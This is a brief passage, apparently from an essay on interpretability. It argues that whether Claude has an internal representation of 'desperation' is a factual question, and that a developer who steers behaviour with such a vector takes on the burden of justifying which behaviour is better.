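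The objections weaken hypotheses about what a trained network represents the least. Whether Claude has a vector for desperation is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on whether desperation is good, whether Claude feels it, or whether people handle it well. But once a developer uses the vector to change the model's behaviour, the vector becomes a component of the system, and the developer has to say which behaviour is better and why.
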